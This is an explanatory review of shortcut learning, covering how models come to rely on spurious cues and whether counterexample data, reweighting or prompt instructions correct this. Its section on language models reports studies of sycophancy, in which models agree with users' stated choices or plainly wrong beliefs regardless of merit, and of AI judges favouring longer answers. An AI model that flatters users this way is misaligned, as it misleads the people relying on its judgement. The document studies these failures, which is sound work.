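# Verbal instructions and counterexample data as ways to stop AI models relying on unwanted cues

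## What is an unwanted cue, and how can one be removed?

A machine-learning model learns a task from examples that pair an input with a right answer. Several properties of the input usually correlate with the answer, but only some of them are reasons for it, and a model can score well by relying on the others. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and based much of its prediction on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Researchers call this shortcut learning, or reliance on a spurious correlation.

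An invented example makes the mechanism easy to count. A developer wants a model to sort restaurant reviews into positive and negative, and has 1,000 labelled reviews. In 950 of them the exclamation mark agrees with the label: the positive reviews have one and the negative reviews don't. A rule that reads what the review says about the meal is right in 900. It slips on sarcasm, on mixed verdicts and on a few wrong labels. If the two rules' mistakes have nothing to do with each other, the reviews divide like this:

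| | Content rule right | Content rule wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exclamation mark agrees with the label | 855 | 95 |
| Exclamation mark disagrees with the label | 45 | 5 |

Training adjusts the model to make fewer errors on these reviews. A model that follows the mark makes 50 errors, while one that follows the content makes 100. The mark and the content give different verdicts on 140 reviews, and the mark is right in 95 of those, so a model that combines only these two verdicts can't do better than following the mark every time.

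Adding more reviews of the same kind does not remove the model's reason to use the mark. With 100,000 reviews, relying on the mark produces 5,000 errors and relying on the content produces 10,000, so the larger dataset only strengthens the evidence in favor of the mark. Geirhos and colleagues note more generally that shortcuts survive when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude, because the bias grows with it.

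In practice, adding more ordinary training data helps slightly more than the arithmetic suggests. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) used a task in which a model decides how one sentence, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis. A model that saw only the hypothesis scored 69%. One test rewrote the premises so that the same hypothesis appeared with two different labels. On this test, a model trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs scored 44.6%, and one trained on 500,000 scored 54.3%, against 90.4% on ordinary test data. A model trained on 8,300 pairs that included rewritten ones scored 64.6%. Using sixty times as much ordinary data therefore added about ten points, while including rewritten pairs added twenty without increasing the amount of data.

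### Why a weaker cue can still win

The counting argument understates the problem, because a model can rely on a cue even when the cue predicts the label less well than the content does. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily the model can extract it from the input). They built artificial data in which the intended feature was right 90% of the time and the cue less often. When they scaled up the cue enough to make it much easier to extract, the networks relied on it. Linear models showed little of this bias, and deeper networks showed more. An exclamation mark is extremely easy to extract, whereas the verdict on the meal is spread over the whole text.

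LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved something similar for a small network. In their data, the label always depends on whether two inputs match, while a third input, the cue, agrees with the label most of the time. The network learns the cue first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies most examples by a wide margin, those examples barely change its weights, and the intended feature stays small. If the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs to the network grows, accuracy on them also tends to zero, even with roughly enough data to have taught the network the intended rule had the cue been absent. For a fixed share, such as the 5% in the reviews, preliminary evidence suggests a milder effect, in which the network eventually learns the intended rule but doesn't forget the cue.

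Language models that have already been trained on a lot of text can behave differently. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested two versions of GPT-3 on almost exactly the invented example. They put 16 labelled reviews in the prompt, with sentiment and final punctuation fitting the labels equally well, then tested the models on reviews where the two pointed to different labels. Across this and other surface features, both versions generally went by sentiment. On tasks with pairs of sentences, though, the version without instruction tuning tended to follow shallow features such as word overlap. The invented example therefore illustrates long training on skewed data better than it illustrates putting a few examples in a prompt.

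### The terms

An unwanted cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a reason for it, so a model that relies on it fails when the data change. The intended feature is the one the developer wants the model to base its decision on, here the reviewer's opinion of the meal. Whether a feature is an unwanted cue depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of photographs of water birds and land birds. The background is an unwanted cue if the goal is to classify the bird by its body, but it is the relevant feature if the goal is to classify the bird by habitat.

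Data are out of distribution when they differ systematically from the training data, for example because the cue no longer goes with the label. A test set drawn at random from the same pool as the training reviews won't reveal the problem, because a model that follows the exclamation mark would score 95% on it, while one that uses the content would score 90%. A reversed-cue test reverses the link between cue and label found in training. If the exclamation mark agrees with the label in only 50 of 1,000 test reviews, the accuracy of a model that follows the mark falls to 5%, while that of a model that uses the content stays near 90%.

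Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, ran such a test on real restaurant reviews. In the training set, every review that mentioned ambiance had a sentiment score of 3 or 4 out of 4, and every other review scored 2 or less. This pattern was reversed in the test set.

A scope test checks whether a correction applies where it should and leaves other behaviour alone. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, give the example of a user who wants only code, with no commentary, in reply to specific Python coding questions. A request to write a queue class in Python is in scope, while a question about the Haitian revolution is clearly not. The most useful test prompts are near misses, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing, where replying with only code would make no sense.

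### Two cues in language models

Answer length is the best-known unwanted cue in AI systems that grade text. Longer answers are often better, so a grader trained on human choices can learn to favour length itself. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, examined comparisons that human annotators called a tie. When the judge picked a winner in these cases, it chose the longer response 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Not every model has this bias. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses much more than humans did, but Qwen2.5-7B favoured them slightly less than humans did. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that some reward models, which are trained to score answers so that their scores can train another model, penalise length.

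The other cue is the user's stated opinion. Agreeing with it regardless of the merits is called sycophancy. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as which of two names to give a cat, and asked about both options so that a model's own preference cancelled out. When the user first said they had chosen one option, agreement that it was the better choice rose by an average of 24 points, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

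Those questions had no right answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier work on questions with right answers, which found that models agreed with plainly stated wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time, averaged over seven model families.

### Four ways to correct a model

The easiest way to correct the model is to give it a written instruction. The developer can put "judge the review by what it says about the meal and ignore the punctuation" in front of every review. Or, after seeing the mistakes, the developer can write "you are rating reviews with exclamation marks too high", which is verbal feedback, a correction stated in ordinary language. Both sentences name the cue, so someone must already have noticed it. The sentence must also outweigh what the model has already learned from the 1,000 reviews.

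A written principle, such as "Base each judgement on reasons the reviewer would recognise", is more general. It doesn't mention punctuation, and it might cover cues that nobody has listed. A set of such principles is called a constitution, which developers use to generate, judge or explain a model's training data. Stephan and colleagues summarise Constitutional AI as a method in which a language model writes training data that encourages a model to follow high-level rules written by a human. Using a general principle adds a step, because something has to work out that exclamation marks fall under it.

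With an explanation constraint, the developer trains the model on its reasons as well as its answers. One version uses attribution, a score for how much each part of the input influenced a prediction. The developer specifies that the model should not rely on the exclamation mark, and training penalizes high attribution to it. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) did this with input gradients, which measure how much the prediction would change if one part of the input changed slightly. For a language model, the constraint can instead be written reasons to imitate, such as "positive, because the diner praised the soup".

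Counterexamples are training examples for which relying on the cue gives the wrong label, such as "The soup was cold!" The invented dataset already contains 50 of them. The developer can look for more or create them by editing existing reviews, which is called counterfactual augmentation. Changing "The soup was wonderful!" to "The soup was cold!" changes the intended feature and flips the label. Removing the exclamation mark from the original review changes only the cue, so the label stays the same. With enough such reviews, the content rule becomes more accurate than relying on the cue, and ordinary training then discourages reliance on the cue without anyone explaining anything to the model.

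The developer still has to know what to edit. *UNMASK* (2026) automates part of this search by having a language model propose surface patterns in the training texts. The model writes each pattern as a true-or-false test for any input, such as whether the text ends in an exclamation mark.

### Where the words go

The same sentence can enter at three different places, and studies of "instructions" often differ in which one they mean.

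- The prompt at use. The model's weights stay as they were, and the developer has to supply the sentence again with every review.
- The text the model trains on. The sentence can stand in the training prompts, or another model can follow it while writing the answers to imitate. What the model learned then persists when the sentence is gone.
- The judge that scores answers. The developer tells a grading model not to reward exclamation marks. The model in training never reads this, and only the scores reach it.

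The distinction between verbal instructions and examples is therefore not sharp. An instruction given to a judge, or to a model that writes training data, reaches the trained model as examples, and those examples are only as good as the judge's or data-writing model's interpretation of the instruction.

Where an instruction appears can matter more than how it is worded. Wichers and colleagues first added a sentence at test time saying that reviews of every category can have any score, which made only a small difference. They then changed the training prompts to tell the model to use the cue, by scoring reviews that mention ambiance higher. When tested without this instruction, the model relied on the cue much less, and the best wording recovered most of the accuracy lost to the skewed data. They hypothesize that a model that uses the cue on request during training doesn't learn to use it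 unasked.

### Two standards of comparison

The obvious way to judge whether a model still relies on a cue is to measure its performance when the cue changes. Reversing the cue gives the sharpest test, but a test with the cue absent or random is closer to the conditions in which many models are used.

The other standard is superficial satisfaction, or how easily a model can meet the developer's measure of the correction while still using the cue. A model under the attribution penalty might shift its reliance from the exclamation mark to the capital letters that tend to come with it. A model that has learned to give reasons might write about the soup while still counting exclamation marks.

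Parikh found that models can resist one cue for sycophancy without resisting another. Many newer models agree less when the user adds "right?" to a claim than when the user asks neutrally. But every model that significantly resisted "right?" agreed with a preference stated without the tag at least as often as with the neutral question. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, agreement fell by 28 points under "right?" and rose by 48 when the user announced a settled choice. A developer who tested only with "right?" would have passed these models. Parikh can't say what training produced this, and the resistance might reflect a judgement that happens to correlate with the tag.

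### When the cue is legitimate

Removing a cue everywhere can be a mistake, because a cue that misleads a model in one situation may be needed for safety in another. *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that uses the speed of the car in the next lane. The self-driving car shouldn't run a red light because the other car does, or brake because the other car is slowing to turn. At a pedestrian crossing, however, the other car's braking may be the only sign of a person whom the self-driving car's own sensors can't see.

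Their method has two stages. First, people mark which features should count in each example from a small part of the training data, and a model learns to predict those marks. Then a second model learns the task with the features that shouldn't count blanked out or scrambled. In one experiment, they blurred and cropped the bird in 5% of the bird photographs, so that the background was fair evidence only in those images. They scored each method on the group of images where it did worst. Ordinary training got 67%. A standard remedy, which trains for the worst combination of bird and background but ignores blur, got only 60%. The two-stage method got 72.8% with marks on a tenth of the data.

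Some restaurant reviews are ambiguous, like the blurred birds. Neither "What a night!" nor "What a night." describes the meal, so a reader would reasonably take the exclamation mark as a hint. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) treat surface features such as length as partly informative about quality. Users are also often right, so a model that never agreed with them would be no improvement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore grades each user claim for validity, stakes and openness before counting agreement with it as sycophancy.

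## When do counterexamples stop a model using a cue?

The invented restaurant reviews already contain 50 counterexamples, but following the exclamation mark still produces half as many errors as following the content. If the developer adds n more reviews in which the mark points to the wrong label, and the content rule is right in 90% of them, following the mark produces 50 + n errors and following the content produces 100 + 0.1n. The content rule therefore produces fewer errors once the developer adds at least 56 more counterexamples.

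With 56 counterexamples added, the mark still agrees with the label in 950 of 1,056 reviews, so it is still useful for predicting the label. The link disappears only after 900 additions, when the mark agrees with the label in 950 of 1,900 reviews.

A model that had to choose a single rule would switch at 56. Most classifiers add up evidence instead, and the wording of some reviews gives much stronger evidence than that of others. "The soup was wonderful" clearly shows that a review is positive, while "The soup was certainly hot" gives little evidence either way. If the added reviews are half positive and half negative, and the mark is unrelated to the wording among reviews with the same label, the best prediction multiplies the odds from the wording by the odds from the mark.

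| Counterexamples added | Mark agrees with the label | Odds from the mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 19 to 1 |
| 56 | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 300 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 900 | 50% | 1 to 1 |

With 300 additions, if a review's wording makes a negative label twice as likely as a positive one but the review ends in an exclamation mark, the combined odds are 2.7 to 2 in favour of positive. The model therefore labels it positive, which is the more likely label in the training data. Between 56 and 900 additions, the exclamation mark changes the label a model of this kind gives only when the content is unclear, so a test made up of clear reviews would not detect the effect.

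### Two kinds of edit

Few datasets contain 900 natural counterexamples, so developers usually make them with label-flipping edits, which change the intended feature, or with cue-changing edits, which keep the label. (For reward models, the developer edits pairs of answers rather than single texts.)

If the developer edits a copy of every review, either method removes the mark's link to the label completely. With label-flipping edits, the 950 reviews in which the mark agreed with the label produce 950 copies in which it disagrees, and the 50 exceptions produce 50 copies in which it agrees. The originals and copies together contain 1,000 reviews of each kind. Adding or deleting the mark in every copy while keeping the label gives the same totals.

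A label-flipping edit breaks the link between the label and everything the editor leaves unchanged, including cues nobody has noticed, such as a mention of the patio. The editor only has to know what makes a review positive. But if the editor leaves in a good reason for the old label, the edit breaks the link between that reason and the label too. A cue-changing edit leaves the good reasons alone, but it breaks the link only for the cue the editor has identified.

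### People revising film reviews

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Some workers swapped adjectives, some put quotation marks around praise to suggest sarcasm, and some changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". A revision took about five minutes.

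Other workers revised inference pairs, in which the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Each revision changed only one of the two sentences. The whole collection cost $10,778.

Kaushik and colleagues then trained classifiers on about 1,700 original reviews, on the revised versions, or on both. The table gives the accuracy of a support vector machine (SVM), here a simple linear model based on word counts, and of BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text.

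| Training reviews | SVM, originals | SVM, revisions | BERT, originals | BERT, revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revisions | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

The linear model does no better than guessing on revisions when trained on originals, and it does badly on originals when trained on revisions. Both failures follow from the counting argument. Workers had no reason to change a word like "horror", which was associated with negative reviews in the originals and therefore with positive ones in the revisions. For such words, each set tests a model trained on the other with the cue reversed. When the linear model was trained on both sets, "horror" and "romantic" stopped being predictive.

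Another experiment confirmed that the unedited text contained cues. The researchers deleted the passages that workers had edited and trained models on the remaining text, which would have suited either label. Three simple classifiers still labelled 58% to 60% of ordinary test reviews correctly, but BERT did no better than chance.

High accuracy on revised reviews is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same workers wrote the training and test revisions. Tests on other kinds of text are more convincing. With the number of training reviews held equal, including revisions raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts, and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five models and these three datasets, revisions helped in all but one case.

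A model could also do well on both sets while still relying on its cues, by learning to recognise edited text and treat it differently. The researchers checked for this by training BERT to tell revised reviews from originals. It was right 77.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so a model could use this strategy to some extent on film reviews. On the inference pairs, BERT's accuracy was within about three percentage points of that from always giving the most common answer.

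### No gain on new inference data

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained models on the inference pairs from the same collection and tested them on text from other sources. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 1,700 original pairs, on those pairs plus their revisions (8,300 in total), or on 8,300 unrevised pairs. The training premises all describe a scene, while the test premises came from MNLI, an inference dataset that draws on ten sources of text.

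Adding revisions to the 1,700 originals helped, but 8,300 ordinary pairs worked just as well. Huang and colleagues therefore saw no obvious value in paying for revisions, assuming that a worker takes about as long to write a new pair as to revise an old one.

This is consistent with the large gain that Kaushik and colleagues found on rewritten premises. A model that ignores the premise must fail that test, and the revisions corrected this fault. The MNLI result means the correction brought no net benefit on ordinary text from other sources.

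One likely reason is that a minimal edit repeats most of the example it came from, so the edited set showed a few differences more precisely but was less varied. The 8,300 pairs with revisions contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary pairs and 21,500 in the originals alone.

One test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the correct label. Models trained with revisions did worse on this test than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened an existing link between negation words and contradiction.

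### How good evidence drops out

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analyse the problem with a small linear model. The label y is +1 or −1, and each feature equals the label times a strength μ, plus random noise with variance one. Some features are good evidence, and their link to the label is the same everywhere. The cue behaves just like these features in the training data, but its link to the label can change at test time.

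With unlimited data, ordinary least-squares regression gives feature j the weight

w_j = μ_j / (1 + μ_1² + μ_2² + …).

The same formula applies to the cue and the good features. The cue's weight reaches zero only when its strength in the training data is zero. In the running example, that requires 900 added reviews, not 56.

Now an editor makes a flipped copy of every example, changing all the good features to values typical of the opposite label and leaving the cue alone. The cue has its usual link to the label in the originals and the opposite link in the copies. These links cancel, so the regression gives the cue no weight, while the good features keep theirs. The developer gets the intended model without anyone having to name the cue.

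Suppose, though, that there are two good features and the editor changes only one of them. The other stays the same when the label flips, just as the cue does, so the regression treats it like the cue and gives both a weight of zero.

Joshi and He illustrate this with a premise about a lady whose two children are eating a pizza. The hypothesis that the two children are eating something is true. Changing either "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" would make it false. If every editor changes the verb, the model learns to check verbs and ignore numbers.

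Incomplete edits can make the model worse than no edits. In Joshi and He's worked case, the good features together are as strong as the cue, with strength measured by μ². If the edited feature has a quarter of the good features' combined strength, then under the paper's assumptions the mean squared gap between the trained model's output and the ideal model's is 0.30 with the edits and 0.17 without them. The model trained without edits partly relies on the cue, whereas the one trained with edits doesn't use three quarters of the good evidence.

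To look for the same effect in real data, they sorted the human edits by type, such as inserting words, replacing single words, or adding and removing negation. They trained RoBERTa on 1,400 inference pairs, half of them originals and half edits of a single type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on other insertions, against 74.9% for the model trained on ordinary pairs. But it did worse than that model on single-word replacements (67.8% against 75.2%) and negation edits (55.0% against 69.3%). Training on edits that replaced whole phrases transferred better, probably because that category is so broad.

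The effect was milder on their other dataset, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Training with single-word edits beat ordinary training on every type of edit they tested. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits, so most of the data still contained the unedited evidence. That may be why the model kept using most of it.

When Joshi and He fixed the number of inference pairs at 1,400, accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more types of edit. Collecting more edits of the usual kind didn't have the same effect. The edited data beat ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples; above that, ordinary data did better. Joshi and He take this as a sign that workers keep making the same few types of change.

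The effect of edited data also depends on the model. On MNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% with ordinary data, a difference small enough that it could be noise. RoBERTa, which learned from more text, scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data. A stronger model can already use more of the good evidence in ordinary examples, so it loses more accuracy when the edits leave some of that evidence out.

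### How edits can strengthen another cue

The negation result arises because workers who have to make a true hypothesis false with a small change often insert "not" or "no". Joshi and He found that a larger share of hypotheses containing negation words were labelled contradiction after the edits than before.

On pairs that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, the models trained on edited data were less accurate than those trained on ordinary data. Accuracy was 49.6% against 57.5% on the version with "and false is not true", and 55.7% against 63.3% on natural MNLI examples.

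The same could happen with the restaurant reviews. If every worker turned positive reviews into negative ones by inserting "not", the edits would stop the model relying on the exclamation mark but teach it to treat "not" as a sign of a negative review. The model would then label "The soup was not bad at all" as negative.

The edits also made word overlap a stronger cue for entailment by raising the share of entailment labels among pairs whose premise contains more than 90% of the hypothesis's words. Joshi and He couldn't measure how this affected the models, because models trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on the relevant test.

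### More varied edits

Broader edits should help if narrow ones are the problem. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) search millions of sentences for passages with the opposite label to the example they want to revise, then ask GPT-3 to work words from those passages into the revision. For a scathing film review, the search found the phrase "one spectacular production", and the revised review praised five "spectacular" minutes and a "high class production".

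Adding about 1,700 CORE revisions to a large set of film reviews raised the accuracy of DeBERTa, another pretrained classifier, from 75.3% to 78.1% on Twitter posts, from 84.6% to 90.8% on another film-review dataset, and from 90.0% to 92.0% on Yelp. The same number of human revisions gave 75.8%, 88.2% and 91.3% on the same three datasets. On test reviews that people had revised, human revisions gave higher accuracy than CORE's, 88.5% compared with 86.4%. CORE still depends on human work, because its search model was trained on the human revisions.

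Dixit and colleagues tested inference models on HANS, which catches models that treat shared words as a sign of entailment. Models with ordinary training scored 68.2%. Adding CORE's edits, which GPT-3 makes using retrieved words, raised the score to 72.6%, while adding GPT-3 edits made without those words lowered it to 64.4%. GPT-3's edits therefore reduced reliance on word overlap when it had varied material to work with, and otherwise increased it.

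*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) departs further from the original text. It uses a version of GPT-2 trained only on positive or only on negative sentences. The model must include the content words of the original, such as "film" or "plot devices", but can otherwise write a new sentence.

Each method added 2,203 examples. These looser rewrites raised accuracy on Amazon reviews from 90.4% to 91.9%, as did human revisions. Two automatic methods that make minimal edits reached 90.0% and 91.0%. On Twitter, human revisions reached 80.3%, compared with 78.9% for the best of the looser rewrites. All these gains are small, partly because the classifier was already good.

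Giving a model more freedom to rewrite examples doesn't always help. When Howard and colleagues dropped the requirement to include the original's content words, GPT-2 produced reviews more or less unrelated to the originals, and accuracy fell on every test except the one drawn from the same source as the training data. Making more rewrites stopped helping on Amazon reviews but kept helping on expert-edited film reviews.

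Both methods produce many wrong labels. Dixit and colleagues checked a sample and found errors in 41% of the film-review edits and 40% of the inference edits. Only about half of 50 sentences from the tighter of Howard and colleagues' two variants had changed sentiment.

Counterexample data can still help when some of the edits fail, though the developer needs more of it. The restaurant reviews suggest why. A failed edit keeps its exclamation mark and still receives the opposite label, so it counts against the mark just as a successful edit does. However, failed edits make the content rule less accurate. If 40% of the edits fail, that rule is wrong in 42% of the added reviews instead of 10%, and the developer needs 87 additions rather than 56 before the rule overtakes the mark.

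### Changing the cue and keeping the label

Cue-changing edits avoid losing good evidence, because everything except the cue stays the same. The goal is counterfactual invariance. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022), which builds on 2021 work by Veitch and colleagues, defines this as the model having the same internal representation of a text as of any version that would have existed had only the cue been different. For example, the model should represent a restaurant review the same way as the review the same diner would have written about the same meal if they had liked exclamation marks more or less.

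Feder, Wald and colleagues apply this to hospital notes in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*. Patients with certain conditions tend to see certain caregivers, so a model that should diagnose the condition can learn the caregiver's writing style instead, and then do badly at another hospital. The researchers estimated what a different caregiver would have written about each patient, based on how the notes of patients with similar medication and laboratory results had changed when that caregiver took over. They added these estimated notes to the training data with the diagnosis unchanged. On notes from outside the training hospital, precision rose by more than seven points and recall by more than eight.

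The developer can avoid the work of editing by giving the existing exceptions more weight in training. In the restaurant data, each of the 50 exceptions would have to count 19 times as much as an ordinary review to remove the link between the mark and the label. With unlimited data, this works as well as perfect edits.

Reweighting is less reliable with limited data, because half of the total weight rests on just 50 reviews, and any oddity in one of them counts 19 times as much as it would in one of the other reviews. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 weighted reviews are worth only about 190 equally weighted ones. Feder and colleagues prove a bound on the error from reweighting that grows as the cue and the label become more closely linked. Their bound for edited data doesn't grow for that reason, but it does grow as the edits get further from what people would really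 have written. Editing is therefore the better choice when exceptions are rare and the edits are good.

The researchers also tested the idea on real restaurant reviews, selected so that mentioning the food correlated with the overall rating. A simple classifier trained on these reviews was 64% accurate once the correlation was gone, compared with 85% for one trained without the skew. Giving more weight to the reviews that broke the correlation raised accuracy to 68%. Adding reviews that a language model wrote without further guidance instead lowered it from 64% to 62%. The best result, 75%, came from matching each review with others that had similar ratings but differed from it in whether they mentioned food, then having the model rewrite the review in their style. This recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

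Imperfect edits can work better than weighting. In a simulation, Feder and colleagues deliberately moved the cue only part of the way to its new value. When the cue was strong, the edits beat weighting even if they moved it only a fifth of the way on average.

Mouli and colleagues describe a failure that careful editing doesn't prevent. Their invented task is to predict whether a product review is helpful, regardless of what the reviewer thinks of the product. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward, sounding positive about products they like and negative about ones they dislike. The rest are sarcastic, sounding positive about products they dislike and neutral about ones they like.

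Suppose an editor gets a helpful review with a positive tone and has to write what the reviewer would have said with the opposite opinion. The editor will naturally guess that the reviewer is sincere and likes the product, and so write a negative version. But if the reviewer was being sarcastic, the right version would have been neutral. When every editor makes the most likely guess, the edited data never pair a positive text with its neutral counterpart, so training doesn't stop the model from treating neutral reviews differently from positive ones.

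Mouli and colleagues prove that edits based only on a text's most likely context generally impose a weaker condition than counterfactual invariance. They propose giving the editor every plausible context instead.

### Counterexamples written by newer language models

Language models can now write label-flipping edits cheaply. *COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to break a text into short statements, each with a subject, predicate and object. It then checks which words several classifiers rely on to predict the label. Words that most of them rely on count as real reasons, and words that only a minority rely on count as likely cues. The language model rewrites the statements containing real reasons to flip the label, keeps those containing cues, and shuffles or drops some of the rest before turning the result back into text.

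The vote is a weak point because this method would count the exclamation mark as a real reason if every classifier had learned to rely on it.

With the added examples, BERT's accuracy rose from 91.5% to 95.4% on film reviews and from 86.2% to 90.1% on the inference data that Kaushik and colleagues had used. On human-revised test sets, it rose from 52.3% to 87.2% for reviews and from 70.2% to 75.8% for inference. The large gain on revised reviews starts from an oddly low baseline. In the 2019 experiments, BERT got 88.3% of human-revised reviews right after training on 19,000 original reviews alone.

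Jin and colleagues also trained BERT on long film reviews and tested it on other datasets, scoring how well it ranked positive texts above negative ones. On Yelp, their method raised the score from 61.2 to 74.0. AugGPT, which has a language model write varied examples without trying to break cues, reached 71.6. On short film reviews, the two methods were almost equal, at 83.2 and 83.0. Varied examples alone therefore seem to provide most of the improvement on new data.

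Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, ranked two-word phrases in the hypotheses by how well they predicted the label. "Nobody is" appeared 1,784 times, always in examples labelled contradiction. For examples containing the top phrases, GPT-5-mini rewrote the premise so that the same hypothesis got a different label. He kept only the edits that two language models both accepted. In a validation set built the same way, exactly half of the examples containing "nobody is" were contradictions.

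He scored a small classifier by consistency, the share of pairs in which it labels both the original and the edited version correctly. A model that reads only the hypothesis scores zero by design. The classifier had 89.4% accuracy on ordinary data but 63.5% consistency. Further training on about 14,600 originals and as many edited copies raised consistency to 81.0% but lowered accuracy on ordinary data to 84.1%. When he mixed in an equal number of ordinary examples and drew a fresh sample for each pass through the data, consistency was again 81.0% and accuracy on ordinary data was 88.4%.

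Most of the loss on ordinary data was avoidable in this experiment, but the improvement levelled off and the classifier still failed on about one pair in five. Román Jaimes chose the test phrases with the same ranking method and produced the test edits with the same pipeline as in training, so the result covers only the cues he targeted and the style of edit he trained on. He didn't test the classifier on MNLI, where the human edits had brought no advantage.

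## Does an instruction in the prompt stop a model using a cue?

Training on counterexamples can take thousands of edits. With a language model, a developer can instead try adding one sentence to the prompt, such as "ignore the punctuation". This takes almost no effort and doesn't require access to the model's weights.

An instruction in the prompt helps only if the model can detect the cue and the instruction outweighs the model's existing preference. Wichers and colleagues added an instruction at test time to the prompts of a model trained on skewed reviews, and it made little difference. The most informative experiments use both instructions and examples to push a model towards the same feature.

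### Sixteen examples that fit two rules

Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 16 labelled examples that two features explained equally well, and measured which feature it preferred. They then tested how easily a developer could change that preference. The examples were reviews, toxic comments, inference pairs and yes-or-no questions. In each test, one feature was the one the dataset is normally used to predict, such as sentiment or entailment, and the other was an alternative such as length, punctuation or topic.

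The prompt contained eight examples of each label. The researchers then gave the model 1,200 new examples on which the two features pointed to opposite labels, so a score of 50% means no preference. They tried these changes to the prompt one at a time:

- An instruction before the examples that named the feature to use. For punctuation, it asked whether the review ended with an exclamation mark or a period.
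- A template explanation with each example, for instance that the review ends with an exclamation mark and the answer is therefore 1.
- Disambiguating examples in place of half the original ones. Only the chosen feature gave the right label for these, so they were counterexamples to the other feature.
- Meaningful label words, such as "short" and "long" instead of 1 and 0.

The first row of the table shows how often each model followed the chosen feature without help, and the other rows show the change from that rate in percentage points. Davinci is the base model, while text-davinci-002 was trained further to follow instructions. The averages for the standard feature leave out sentiment, which both models already followed.

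| | Davinci, towards the alternative | Text-davinci-002, towards the alternative | Davinci, towards the standard feature | Text-davinci-002, towards the standard feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 46.9% | 30.5% | 39.5% | 59.1% |
| Instruction | −2.4 | +24.2 | +1.6 | +12.2 |
| Template explanation | +14.3 | +33.8 | +14.4 | +6.9 |
| Disambiguating examples | +18.6 | +21.1 | +12.9 | +9.4 |
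| Label words | +15.6 | +24.4 | +11.9 | +7.1 |

Instructions had almost no effect on the base model, but examples did. For text-davinci-002, instructions worked slightly better than examples in both directions, so whether a model can use a verbal correction seems to depend on its training. *Focus On This, Not That!* (2024) extends that training to prompts that specify which features to use or ignore.

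The results behind these averages differ greatly between features. The next table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed the alternative feature when the researchers steered it towards that feature.

| Alternative feature | No change | Instruction | Template explanation | Disambiguating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant review | 8% | 99% | 74% | 99% |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 35% | 63% | 44% | 35% |
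| Length of the hypothesis | 27% | 34% | 54% | 40% |
| Word overlap | 39% | 35% | 42% | 52% |
| Final punctuation | 1% | about 15% | 50% | 2% |

The instruction and the examples both worked for topic. For negation, only the instruction made much difference. For word overlap, the instruction lowered the score by 3.8 points, while the examples raised it by 12.7. Si and colleagues suspect that the model has trouble recognising features like overlap at all.

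The punctuation result shows how strong an existing preference can be. In the disambiguating examples, punctuation matched all 16 labels and sentiment matched only eight, so a classifier that picked the feature with fewer errors would have used punctuation. But text-davinci-002 followed punctuation on only 2% of the test reviews. Si and colleagues suggest that a model may partly use the examples to recognise a familiar task, without learning the rule that links these inputs to their labels.

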